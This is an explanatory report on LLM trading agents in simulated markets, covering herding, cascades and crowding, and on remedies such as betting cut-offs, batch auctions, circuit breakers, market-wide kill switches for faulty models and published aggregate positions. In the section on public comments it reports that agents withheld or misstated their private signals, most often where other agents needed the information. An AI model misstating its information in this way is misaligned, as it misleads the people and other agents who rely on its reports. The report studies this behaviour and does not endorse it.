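In a further test, Hansen and Lee told the agents whenever herding was optimal and whether to buy or sell. They describe this as guiding the agents to maximize profit, which understates how specific the advice was. When the event was uncertain, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, although it was optimal in 82%. Their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experimental currency. Nova Pro never herded, even with this advice. Telling agents only that they were professional traders trained to maximize profits had little effect.

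The agents' higher profits did not always come with better prices. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a later draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, simulated markets of 100 trades in which traders made each type of decision as often as in the experiment. When traders behaved like the agents given the advice, the typical price approached the true value faster than with the other agents or with people. In at least three-quarters of these markets, the final price was within 0.13 of the asset's value. But a few markets settled into a cascade based on wrong signals, and in the worst one the price was off by 99.99 out of a possible 100. A regulator might therefore prefer agents that follow their own signals, while the firms running the agents would earn more from ones that copy when copying is profitable.

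The agents' reluctance to copy may not carry over to real markets. In *AI and Financial Stability*, conference slides discussing the study, Liu asks what would count as private information for an AI agent, since almost everything available to it is public. He also suggests that the professionals who help train models may have taught them not to herd. The four models are old by now, and even they differed in how they reacted to signals. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

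### Reading a price that does not move

Galanis ran markets in which three agents traded in a fixed order with an automated market maker and had to learn from each other's trades. Under the market maker's pricing rule, a trader that cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to its own probability estimate. Each price should therefore show what the last trader believed, as in the drug forecast with turns.

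Three facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, determined the security's value. In the first three settings, each agent knew one fact. The table shows how prices should move if all the agents reason correctly, and what share of markets ended within 0.1 of the right value.

| Setting | The security pays 1 if | Price after each agent's first trade, in theory | Four strongest teams, January 2026 | Newer models, April 2026 |
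|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are yes (all three are) | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | all three are yes (the third is no) | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are yes (they are) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes (all three are) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 22% | 17% |

The medium setting requires little inference, because the last agent knows that the third fact is no and can set the price to 0 without looking at earlier trades. In the hard setting, the last agent has to work out from the two earlier prices that both other facts are yes.

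In the very hard setting, each agent knows the two facts that the other agents are missing. The first agent sees two yeses, so it knows the security pays only if its own missing fact is no, and it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone can tell from the price of 0.5 that the second and third facts are not both no.

The second agent sees the first and third facts. If the third were no, it would know that the second was yes. It would then have all three facts and move the price to 0 or 1. Because it leaves the price at 0.5 instead, the last agent can infer that the third fact is yes. The last agent can see that the other two are also yes, so it should sell until the price reaches 0.

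This is hard because the useful evidence is the absence of a trade. The setting is based on the "dirty faces" puzzle. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognize it in the market.

With GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10% of the markets in this setting ended with a confidently wrong price and 66% ended near 0.5. Across all the January teams, the figures were 30% and 38%. Newer models have replaced these too, so the April 2026 results may not describe current agents.

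LLM agents can evidently use earlier trades when the inference takes only a few steps, though Hansen and Lee's agents mostly failed to do so. Newer models may explain some of the difference. The market also helps, because a price that can take any value reveals more than an order to buy or sell one unit.

### More talk and more trading

In half of the market set-ups, Galanis let the agents post public comments. Honest comments would have settled every market immediately. But prices were no more accurate with comments than without, even though the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small improvement.

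The agents often kept their information to themselves. Their private notes averaged about 84 words and their public comments 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or misstated it. Agents withheld or misstated their signals more often in the three harder settings, where others most needed the information, than in the easy one.

Some secrecy makes sense for a trader that will trade again, but the agents timed it badly. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and agents were more open in rounds three, six and nine, even when round six was not the last. The first two traders were hardly more open on their final turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. The agents seem to have reacted to the numbers of rounds mentioned in the instructions instead of planning ahead. Telling them to consider future rounds made little difference.

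Longer trading did not help either. In theory, one trade by each agent is enough to reveal the answer, so more rounds help only if agents use them to correct earlier errors, and on average they did not. In January, Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier markets. Prices were no more accurate, and the agents became more secretive.

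These results concern agents competing for money. Agents that share a goal would have no reason to hide what they know, so honest messages would be a simpler remedy for them than trading in turn.

### When acting in turn helps

Acting in turn helps most when each move reveals a lot and the agents have different evidence. If they have the same evidence, acting in turn can do more harm than acting at the same time. Suppose ten copies of a model read the same positive document about the drug and submit their probabilities in turn, each treating the earlier figures as separate evidence. The first submits 39%, the second 49% and the tenth 96%. In the sealed forecast, all ten would correctly have submitted 39%. Agents that learn from each other therefore need to know how much of their evidence they share.

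Crowding is easier to fix. If the delivery vans leave one at a time and each can see how many have already taken the side road, the first thirty take it and the rest use the highway. The agents don't need to interpret anyone's signal or toss a coin.

A bank run can start like an ordinary cascade, with a few depositors acting on misleading signals and others following them, but it is riskier because each withdrawal also weakens the bank. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, conformity becomes harder to reverse as more agents join. A favorable public report that would end an ordinary cascade might come too late to save the bank.

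Acting in turn also takes time. If each agent needs ten seconds to reason, a hundred agents need almost 17 minutes, which is too long in a market where prices change every second. Agents may also not want to go early. In Galanis's first set of markets, the third trader gained about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the same few teams played many markets, but it gives agents a reason to wait, as informed bettors do in a parimutuel pool.

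Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the first group's choices stay hidden until the whole group has acted. Suppose there are 1,000 agents whose signals are right 60% of the time. If they act in turn from the start, about 370 choose wrongly on average, because a cascade sometimes forms on the wrong choice and nearly all of them follow it. If instead the first 101 choose without seeing each other, and the rest then see the count and follow the majority, about 60 choose wrongly on average, 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. The first 101 do slightly worse than they would in a cascade, so self-interested agents would rather be in the second group, but an operator that runs all the agents can assign them to either.

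## Timing rules: betting cut-offs, batch auctions and trading halts

An operator that runs every agent can decide which act first. A racetrack or stock exchange can't decide that for its customers, but it can set rules on when they may act.

### Computer betting at New York's racetracks

The New York Racing Association (NYRA) runs the parimutuel pools at Saratoga, Belmont Park and Aqueduct. About 20 groups bet in these pools by computer, a practice called computer-assisted wagering (CAW). Such groups began betting at American tracks about two decades ago, before LLM agents existed. Their programs estimate each horse's chances, look for odds that don't match the estimates, and can place thousands of bets within seconds. According to Daily Racing Form's *Global Symposium on Racing* (2025), the programs work best when they can predict how their own bets will change the odds, so they bet as late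 as possible. Betting late also keeps their information from other bettors.

Other customers disliked backing a horse at 5–1 a few seconds before the start and finding, once the race was under way, that its odds had dropped to 5–2. In July 2021 NYRA stopped high-speed betting on the winner in the last minutes before a race. Hegarty (2021), in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs*, reported that the computer groups then left that pool and the amount bet in it fell by about 12% per race. Most of the public's money arrived after the cut-off, so the programs could no longer predict the final odds.

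In February 2026 NYRA extended the limits to its other pools. High-speed betting must stop two minutes before the scheduled start in the win pool and one minute before it in the other pools, according to NYRA's announcement, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026). News reports disagree on whether the new cut-off is one minute or two. Two bets that require picking the winners of several races remain closed to the computer groups.

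The confusion probably comes from the countdown clock. TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026) explains that the display switches from two minutes to one when 1 minute 59 seconds remain, so a "one-minute" rule takes effect almost two minutes before the scheduled start. Loading the horses into the gate adds more time, so ordinary bettors have about three minutes to bet after the cut-off.

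The rule limits the speed of betting but not the size of bets. NYRA counts betting as computer-assisted only if it exceeds six bets per second, so the groups can keep betting after the cut-off if they slow down. At six bets per second, a program could still place over a thousand bets in three minutes.

The new limits started on February 5, but NYRA suspended them the next day for technical upgrades and brought them back on February 11. NYRA measured the limits' effect on volatility in the exacta pool, where bettors pick the first two horses in order. The average change in late odds across all the horses in a race fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 between February 11 and May 25. The computer groups' share of all betting fell from 20–22% to 12–13%.

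Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reported that two groups had left entirely, accounting for most of the decline. TDN's *With Guardrails In Place, CAW Play At NYRA Has Fallen* instead quotes David O'Rourke, NYRA's chief executive, as saying that no group had left completely, though some were "dramatically down". As the theory of late betting predicts, betting changed most in the pools whose odds the public can see, according to O'Rourke, who said this may be because the groups don't want to reveal their intentions.

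The groups that stayed now place most of their bets just before the new cut-off. They still can't see each other's bets in time to respond, so for them the rule has only made the deadline earlier. But everyone else can now see how those bets changed the odds before deciding.

One winter month is a weak baseline for the volatility figures, but evidence from other tracks is consistent with them. TrueNicks' *NYRA to Throttle CAW in All Pools Minute Before Post* cites studies by the economist Marshall Gramm, who found that similar limits greatly reduced late swings in the win pools at Del Mar and Santa Anita. Large swings remained much more common at Churchill Downs, Keeneland and Gulfstream Park, which had no such limits.

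The effect on revenue is harder to judge. Total betting with NYRA fell 23.9% in the first quarter, but the computer groups accounted for only about five percentage points of that, and the new rules applied for only about half the quarter. NYRA also canceled nine days of racing because of weather.

Summer looked much better. At Saratoga, according to Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026), computer betting fell by 24.2% from the year before, other betting rose by 10.2% and the total rose by 3.5%. The computer groups' share fell from 19.5% to about 14%. However, the weather was mostly good, and Saratoga held 206 turf races, up from 176. Turf races had more horses on average, which tends to attract more bets. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) also raises the possibility that NYRA counts a computer group's slower bets as ordinary betting,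 in which case some of the shift is only a change of label.

### Stable odds can be less accurate

NYRA set out to make late odds steadier, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose two horses have equal chances before anyone gets a signal. Two hundred informed bettors each have an independent signal that is right 75% of the time, and two hundred casual bettors have none. Half the casual bettors bet early and half in the last two minutes. Everyone stakes one unit, and casual bettors split evenly between the horses unless they learn something from the odds.

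Without a cut-off, informed bettors wait until the last second. If the track makes them bet two minutes before the close and half of them leave, the outcome depends on what the late casual bettors do.

| | Winner's market probability two minutes before the close | At the close | Informed bettors' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 50% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Cut-off, late bettors ignore the odds | 62.5% | 58% | 29% |
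| Cut-off, late bettors back the favorite | 62.5% | 75% | 0% |

The signals together identify the winner almost with certainty, so all three closing figures are too low. The odds are steadiest in the second row, where they are also least accurate. The odds move by 12.5 percentage points in both the first and third rows, but they finish closer to the truth in the third because late bettors have learned from the informed bets.

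A cut-off can drive informed bettors away. Once others can follow their bets, informed bettors only break even, and the track's fee would turn that into a loss. A track that wants accurate odds therefore needs some bettors to read the board, but not so many that bringing new information stops being worthwhile.

New York's lower volatility looks more like the second row than the third, though real pools are far more complicated. In Japan, Hanyu and colleagues found that changes in the last five minutes carried information that the final odds only partly reflected. Researchers could run the same test on New York's races before and after February 2026. If ordinary bettors now learn from the computer groups' bets, late changes in the odds should predict returns less accurately than they used to.

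### Frequent batch auctions

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so the advantage goes to the fastest order instead of the last one. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $50.00 when public news makes them worth $50.10. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while ten other traders try to buy the shares first. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer is too late ten times in eleven and loses $100 each time. Dealers charge all their customers more to cover such losses.

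Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that exchanges should replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short, fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders.
2. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
3. It finds the price at which the two amounts match. Buyers willing to pay more than this and sellers willing to accept less all trade at that one price.
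4. It publishes the price and starts the next auction. Unfilled orders stay in unless traders withdraw them.

In the example, the dealer now usually has time to withdraw. If the auctions are a tenth of a second apart, a trader who is one millisecond faster than the dealer benefits only when the news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, or 1% of the time. Even then, the ten traders have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price close to $50.10, which leaves the dealer with almost no loss.

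Traders in a batch auction order simultaneously, so they can't see each other's orders in time to adjust. Batching works better than a parimutuel pool because traders can name their prices, but a crowd of buyers with no estimate of the asset's value can still push the price too high.

Frequent auctions let traders respond to the previous price only if they can decide before the next auction. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, an LLM agent that needs ten seconds to reason would miss a hundred of them. Such agents are too slow to join the speed race that batching is meant to end, and they would need much longer intervals to respond to each price. An exchange that held one auction a minute would give them that time, but everyone would have to wait longer to trade.

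*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes the batch auction proposal as a way to fix one specific failure while keeping the rest of the market intact, and reports that major exchanges have not adopted it, though some markets have tried related ideas. Evidence on how well batch auctions work is mixed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (Mastrolia and Xu, 2024) cites two studies. One, of the German electricity market, found that batch auctions would reduce trading but bring prices closer to fundamental value. The other found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced traders' losses to better-informed rivals, but widened the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices less efficient. The studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

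### Auctions that close at a random time

Many stock exchanges set their opening and closing prices in a longer auction, known as a call auction. In a common version, the exchange publishes a provisional price while orders come in, and everyone trades at the final price. This lets traders learn from each other, but it also gives them a reason to wait, as in a parimutuel pool.

Mastrolia and Xu model a seller who can choose when to join a batch auction. If the seller's price is low enough for it to trade, the final price is the average of the prices named in all the orders. For example, if nine other orders average 100 and the seller names 90, the final price is (900 + 90) / 10 = 99. By joining last, the seller can see all nine orders before naming a price. If it has misjudged the asset's value, its order can push the final price away from that value.

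Mastrolia and Xu propose two remedies: closing the auction at a random time and charging higher fees for later orders. In calculations based on data for Alphabet and Apple shares, both led the seller to act earlier. A racetrack could try something similar to the higher fees by paying computer groups smaller rebates on late bets. However, the other traders in Mastrolia and Xu's model don't react to the orders they see, so the model can't show how well those traders would learn from an earlier order.

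A random close makes it risky to delay an order. Suppose an auction will close within 30 seconds, with every second equally likely. If it is still open, the chance that it closes in the next second is about 3% at the start, 10% with ten seconds left before the latest possible close, and 50% with two seconds left. If each extra second of watching makes an agent's order 5% more valuable, but missing the close makes it worthless, the agent should wait until 21 seconds are left. After that, the risk of missing the close outweighs the gain from watching. If each second added 10%, the agent should wait until 11 seconds are left.

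Agents that gain less from waiting act sooner, and the others can learn from them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets*, reach a similar conclusion for betting pools. If nobody knows when betting will end, some informed bettors bet earlier and reveal part of what they know, which brings the odds closer to rational expectations.

Laboratory evidence suggests that closing at a random time can bring only a small improvement. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that some people in the Plott, Wit and Yang experiment, which closed its pools at a random time, still held back their money and gambled on the pool staying open. Kálovcová and Ortmann also used a random close, and their final odds were barely better than if every student had ignored the board. Neither experiment compared random with fixed closing times, so the odds might have been even worse with a known deadline.

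If copies of one model all put the same value on waiting, they may all order in the same second, whatever the closing time. Giving each copy its own random delay would spread out their orders, much as private random numbers helped some models divide jobs between two servers.

The length of the random period matters too. The London Stock Exchange extends its opening and closing auctions by a random period of up to 30 seconds, which might give an LLM agent time for one or two revisions. The exchange operator Cboe closes its periodic auctions at a random point within 100 milliseconds. That makes timing difficult for a fast trading program, but an LLM agent would have no time to respond to what it saw.

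### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, all stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pause gives potential buyers time to arrive and lets everyone check whether there is any real news. This could help LLM agents in particular, since they need time to reason.

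The main objection is that a halt triggered at a known price can cause the selling it is meant to stop. Traders who fear being locked in sell while they can, and economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a 1994 model.

Suppose the index closed at 100 yesterday and stands at 94, one point above the level that triggers a halt. A trader has to sell today. It can sell at 94 now, or wait and sell at 96 if the market recovers, but if there is a halt it expects to get only 90 afterward. Waiting pays as long as the chance of a halt is below one in three:

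96 × (1 − 1/3) + 90 × 1/3 = 94

Each sale brings the index closer to 93 and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. Sales near the threshold are therefore strategic complements, as in a run. If many agents share a model and estimate the chance of a halt in the same way, they could all decide to sell at almost the same moment.

New York's computer groups did something similar when they moved their bets to just before the new cut-off. Betting early did not make the cut-off arrive any sooner, but when a halt depends on a price threshold, a rush to trade ahead of the halt can trigger it.

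China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection. Its new rules halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4 and January 7, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and within minutes of reopening the fall had reached 7%. The authorities suspended the rules after four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the currency, so these two days don't show how much of the fall the rules caused. But the second threshold was only two points below the first, so a small further fall was enough to close the market for the day.

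American halts have a better record. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and none of those days reached the 13% threshold. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm, though its members included the exchanges that operate them. In the crash of May 2010, prices recovered just after a five-second pause. That pause depended on how far waiting orders would have moved the price, not on a fixed daily limit, so traders would have found it harder to sell in anticipation.

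The design of a halt therefore seems to matter more than whether a market has one. Widely spaced thresholds leave traders room to continue after the first stop, and a trigger that is hard to predict gives them less reason to rush to trade before a halt. Danielsson and Uthemann's doubt about halts applies mainly to thresholds that AI systems can predict. But an unpredictable trigger may also discourage buying, because traders can't tell when a halt might lock them in.

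A trading halt also can't by itself correct a mistake that every agent shares. If a thousand agents have read the same false report, 15 more minutes of reasoning may only confirm their decision to sell. The halt would help if it gave somebody time to publish a correction or other investors time to bring in money.

### Stopping faulty models across a market

A kill switch stops a particular trader or program rather than the whole market. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets might also need guardrails that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested researching this question through market simulations such as Project Logos.

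In Kohli's simulation of investment advice, turning off the dominant provider's faulty model could have prevented much of the fall that the model caused. Turning off one model would have achieved little when every provider received the same bad news.

Turning off a model can also do damage. If its agents are buying as well as selling, the market loses those buyers when they are most needed. Agents that manage borrowed money could not reduce their positions, and their owners might have to sell quickly when trading resumed. Firms that expected regulators to switch off a model after a certain loss would have a reason to sell before that point, as they would before an ordinary halt.

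Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, so that they would avoid harmful trades without anyone having to stop them. An agent told to avoid destabilizing the market would still need to know whether many others were about to make the same trade, because its own order might be too small to matter while ten thousand identical orders could cause a crash.

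Regulators would also have to find the agents that run on a faulty model. An exchange can see which broker sent an order, but not which model generated it. Robinhood lets customers choose a model in its app, so a broker like it could presumably stop the in-app agents that use the faulty one. Outside agents that customers have connected may be harder to match to a model, especially if they can switch models.

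## Publishing aggregate positions

Regulators could publish all the agents' total holdings, so that each agent can allow for the others before it acts. Switching off a faulty model, by contrast, has to wait until the model has done some damage. Whether publishing the total helps depends on how agents respond to it, and the effect differs between a betting pool, a crowded trade and a run.

### Pools: a total that changes when agents use it

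If bettors in a large parimutuel pool could act on the final total, their new bets would change it. Suppose 75 of 100 one-dollar bets are on horse A, and the track publishes this and reopens the betting. If the bets rest on independent signals, they make it almost certain that A will win, so a new one-dollar bet on A seems to offer a sure profit of 33 cents. After 100 more bets on A, the profit falls to 14 cents, and after a total of 400 more, it falls to 5 cents. As the odds get closer to the truth, the reward for correcting them shrinks.

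The people who backed A in the first round also see their winnings fall from 33 cents to 5. They would rather have waited for the total, as informed racetrack bettors wait until the last minute to bet. If everyone waits, the published total contains no information. An operator could avoid this by paying first-round bets from a separate pool, so that later bets can't reduce first-round winnings.

Agents also need to know how to interpret a total. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive the share of bets at which the evidence for and against an outcome cancels out. It is 50% when both outcomes start out equally likely, but about 35% in the earlier pool, where outcome 1 started with a 30% probability. If twenty bettors follow that pool's rule and eight back outcome 1, it has only 40% of the money but a posterior probability of about 80%, because so few people would have backed it if it were false, so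 an agent that joined the majority would probably lose.

LLM agents do tend to join the majority. *Music Lab*, a 2006 experiment, let people see how often others had downloaded a song before they chose songs themselves. In October, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reported a similar test in which language models made recommendations while seeing the current counts. All the models moved away from their independent judgment. The average shift was about nine times as large as among people when the counts had a weak influence, and four times as large when they had a strong one. (In the human version, the stronger influence came from listing songs in order of downloads.)

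The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. The comparison between models is more reliable, and those without a reasoning mode shifted 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as those with one. In a betting pool, copying the majority also lowers the payout, which should discourage it somewhat.

### Crowded trades: live counts and late ones

In a crowded trade, agents can use the published total to decide when to stop buying. The asset in the earlier example is worth 100 and trades at 90, and each purchase raises the price by 1 point, so there is room for ten buyers. Suppose five traders discover the trade every minute, have no estimate of the asset's value, and buy if the published count of buyers is below ten.

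| Delay in the count | Buyers before the count shows ten | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 15 | 105 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 110 |
| 4 minutes | 30 | 120 |

A late count can cause agents to enter a trade together and then leave it together. Each minute of delay adds five excess buyers. With a four-minute delay, everyone who arrives in the first six minutes sees room in the trade, and most of them are wrong. When the count shows thirty, all thirty may sell at once and push the price back to 90. If each of them instead sold with a probability of two-thirds, about ten would remain.

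Agents could correct for the delay if they knew how fast others were arriving, but they usually don't know this. In *Trading in Crowded Markets*, by Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, traders who underestimate how crowded the market is aim for larger positions and trade more aggressively. They earn less than they expect because the price already reflects more information than they realize.

In July 2026, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari) compared showing agents a live count of free capacity with showing them a record of past popularity. Fifty LLM agents each had one load a day to ship and ranked three of twenty trucking companies. Each load went to the highest-ranked company with room left, or stayed behind if all three were full. Prices rose at companies that had to turn loads away. The agents always saw each company's total daily capacity. In some runs, they also saw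 how much of it was still free, updated as other loads were assigned. In others, they saw a popularity score based on recent transactions.

Without either addition, the busiest company received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, the three most popular companies had about 46% of first choices, counting recent days more heavily. Showing free capacity cut this to 29%, while the popularity score made no clear difference. The shippers' average gain per load, adjusted for size and distance, rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined gain of shippers and truckers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, as fewer loads stayed behind, so the shippers' improvement didn't come only at the truckers' expense.

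The live count also worked better than using models from three AI companies, which had no clear effect. But Ezaki and colleagues tested free capacity only with GPT-5.4 mini, in five runs. It was also an easy case for publication, because the platform handled the loads one at a time and knew exactly how much room each company had, whereas nobody knows the capacity of a financial trade so precisely.

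### What it is worth to know how crowded a market is

Traders already spend money trying to find out who else is in a trade. *Learning in Crowded Markets* (Kondor and Zawadowski, 2015) studies what happens when traders can pay to learn about the crowd, a question Stein had left open. In the model, traders discover an opportunity one after another without knowing their place in the order, and those who enter early earn more. Each trader decides how much to spend on learning its place and whether to enter.

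In one of their numerical examples, a trader who enters alone gains 1. Each unit of earlier entry by others reduces that gain by 4, while each unit of later entry adds 2, because later buyers make it easier for an early one to sell if it suddenly needs cash. When there are plenty of traders, the equations give these results:

| Cost of learning one's place | Total entry | Combined gain before learning costs |
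|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Low (0.2) | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| High (5) | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Impossible to learn | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the group | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When traders can't learn anything about their place in the order of entry, twice as many enter as should, and they compete away the whole gain. When they can learn it for free, too few enter, because latecomers stay out even though they would help earlier buyers sell. But even traders who know their place will crowd in if the main danger is a shock that makes everyone sell at once.

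Beyond a certain number, adding traders does not change total entry, but it gives each trader more reason to learn its place in the order, so they spend more on research. This spending has no value for the group, because one trader can only be earlier if another is later. A planner choosing for everybody would have all traders enter with the same probability and do no research. As the number of traders grows without limit, research uses up the entire gain unless learning is free.

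This is a good argument for publishing a live count in a market with many competing agents, though Kondor and Zawadowski don't model a regulator. The argument is weaker for a partial or late figure, which reduces the cost of learning but leaves agents with more to learn. The published version of *Learning in crowded markets* (Kondor and Zawadowski, 2019) concluded that opaque markets are more crowded but can still leave traders better off because they spend less on research.

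*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), a study of markets run by LLM agents, found a related trade-off. Too little information could prevent trades that would have benefited both sides, while extra detail could make agents fight harder over how to divide the gains. The best amount of information depended on the model and the rules. The agents in these games had clear goals and known payoffs, so real markets could differ.

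### Runs: why a public figure carries too much weight

In a run, agents want to do what the others do, and this changes how they use public information. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied agents who each choose a number, trying to be close to both a true value and everyone else's choices. Each agent sees a private signal and a public signal, both correct on average.

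Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching the others. The best choice is then:

(1 − r) × (expected true value) + r × (expected average choice)

If r is 0, agents weight each signal by its precision, so the public signal gets a weight of α/(α + β). Otherwise, its weight in equilibrium is:

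α / [α + β(1 − r)]

With equally precise signals and r = 0.75, the weight on the public signal is 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. Suppose the true value is 100, the public signal is 110 and an agent's private signal is 100. The agent's best estimate of the true value is 105. But it knows that the other agents have also seen the 110 and that their private signals are probably centered on 105, so it expects their average estimate to be 107.5. It expects them to expect an average of 108.75, and so on toward 110. Weighing all these steps, the agent chooses 108.

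The agents are rational, but together they end up further from the truth than they need to be. Errors in private signals mostly cancel out across a large group, but the error in the public signal doesn't, because everyone shares it. The table shows the effect when r = 0.75 and the average squared error of a private signal is 1.

| Precision of public signal relative to private | Average squared error of choices | Error if agents weighted signals by precision alone |
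|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One-half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Many readers took this result as a warning against transparency. In a reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) argued that it supports transparency in nearly all realistic cases. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than one-eighth. Central banks spend far more on data than any private forecaster, so their figures are unlikely to be that imprecise.

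The one-eighth limit applies to small improvements in a signal that already exists. The threshold is higher for a regulator deciding whether to publish anything at all. Publishing is worse than silence if α/β is below 2r − 1, which is one-half when r = 0.75. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that this threshold is high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as a private one for publishing to be no worse than silence.

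They also gave an example relevant to agents that share a model, in which all private signals contain a common error. A central bank can publish a figure that contains some of the same error, or ignore part of its data and publish a figure that is half as precise but independent. In one version, with r = 0.5, the average squared error is 0.39 with the more precise figure and 0.35 with the independent one, because the more precise figure repeats some of the error already in the agents' signals.

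Svensson replied in a footnote that the bank's data would be better than this if the bank collected and averaged the private signals. Under that assumption, the error with the precise figure falls to 0.20. A published total of agents' positions is closer to Svensson's case because it combines many private views, but it would still contain any error the agents share.

In the model, matching is a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss, so it has no value for the group. Svensson cites other models in which coordination is useful and more public information is better. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) studies a wider class of models and confirms that strategic complements make agents more sensitive to public information, which makes their total behavior more volatile.

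Strategic substitutes have the opposite effect. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to differ from one another rely more on their private signals. If the public and private signals are equally precise and agents care as much about differing as about being right, the public signal gets only a third of the total weight. In theory, then, a published figure influences agents less in a crowded trade than in a run.

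### How an accurate figure can bring back two outcomes

Depositors or fund investors face a choice between staying and leaving, which is more abrupt than choosing a number. Here a sufficiently accurate public signal can undo the single threshold that global games predict. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, restate the condition for a single equilibrium, which comes from earlier work by Morris and Shin:

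σx ≤ √(2π) × σz²

Let σx be the typical size of the private errors and σz that of the public error, both normally distributed. There is only one equilibrium unless 2.51σz² is less than σx. If σx is 0.3 and σz is 0.5, then 2.51σz² is 0.63, so there is one equilibrium. If σz falls to 0.25, then 2.51σz² is 0.16, and several equilibria become possible. With σx at 0.3, the change happens when σz drops below about 0.35.

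The fund described earlier pays 40 cents on the dollar to investors who redeem. If a regulator publishes an estimate of 0.45 for its strength, with a public error of 0.5, the fund fails when its true strength is below 0.33. With an error of 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which the fund fails when its strength is below 0.01, about 0.57, or 0.98. In the equilibrium with the 0.98 threshold, investors abandon almost any fund because they all expect each other to read 0.45 as a reason to leave.

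When public information is imprecise, investors can't predict each other well because each relies on a different private signal. A precise public estimate lets them predict each other, but it doesn't determine whether everyone will stay or leave. That isn't necessarily bad, since investors might settle on the outcome in which hardly any fund fails. If the estimate is below about 0.28 or above about 0.55, there is again only one equilibrium.

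A regulator may not be able to prevent this by staying silent, because prices are public too. Angeletos and Werning add a financial market in which agents trade on their private signals before deciding whether to run. Agents trade more heavily on better signals, so the price becomes more informative. In their main model, halving the error in private signals cuts the error in the price to a quarter of its previous size.

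Suppose private errors of 0.3 lead to a price error of 0.45. The right side of the condition is then 0.51, so there is one equilibrium. If the private errors fall to 0.15, the price error falls to about 0.11 and the right side to 0.03, so there are several equilibria. More precise private signals help produce a single outcome when the accuracy of public information is fixed, but here they have the opposite effect. This result depends on how well the price reflects private information. If the price contains noise that better private signals can't remove, very precise signals restore the single equilibrium.

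Publishing withdrawals is closest to the case in which agents see a noisy figure for how many others are withdrawing. If private errors are 0.3, the model has a single equilibrium only when that figure is so noisy that a true withdrawal rate of 20% could appear as anything from 2% to 62% within a typical range of errors. Any figure accurate enough to be useful would therefore allow more than one equilibrium.

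Angeletos and Werning treat this instant count as shorthand for people watching others and revising their plans. They report similar results when some agents move early and the rest see a rough count of those early moves. Their historical example is Argentina, where falling bank deposits and a weakening forward rate for the peso made news throughout 2001, before the banks suspended payments.

A regulator could publish a different number, such as how many depositors have promised to stay. In the simulated bank runs of Fu and colleagues, a coalition of depositors could let non-members see how much money its members had locked in. Non-members then put their probability of withdrawing at about 20%, compared with an average that approached 53% when no commitments were possible. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent said it was reassured by the amount of committed deposits and the absence of withdrawals, and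 put its probability of withdrawing at 5%.

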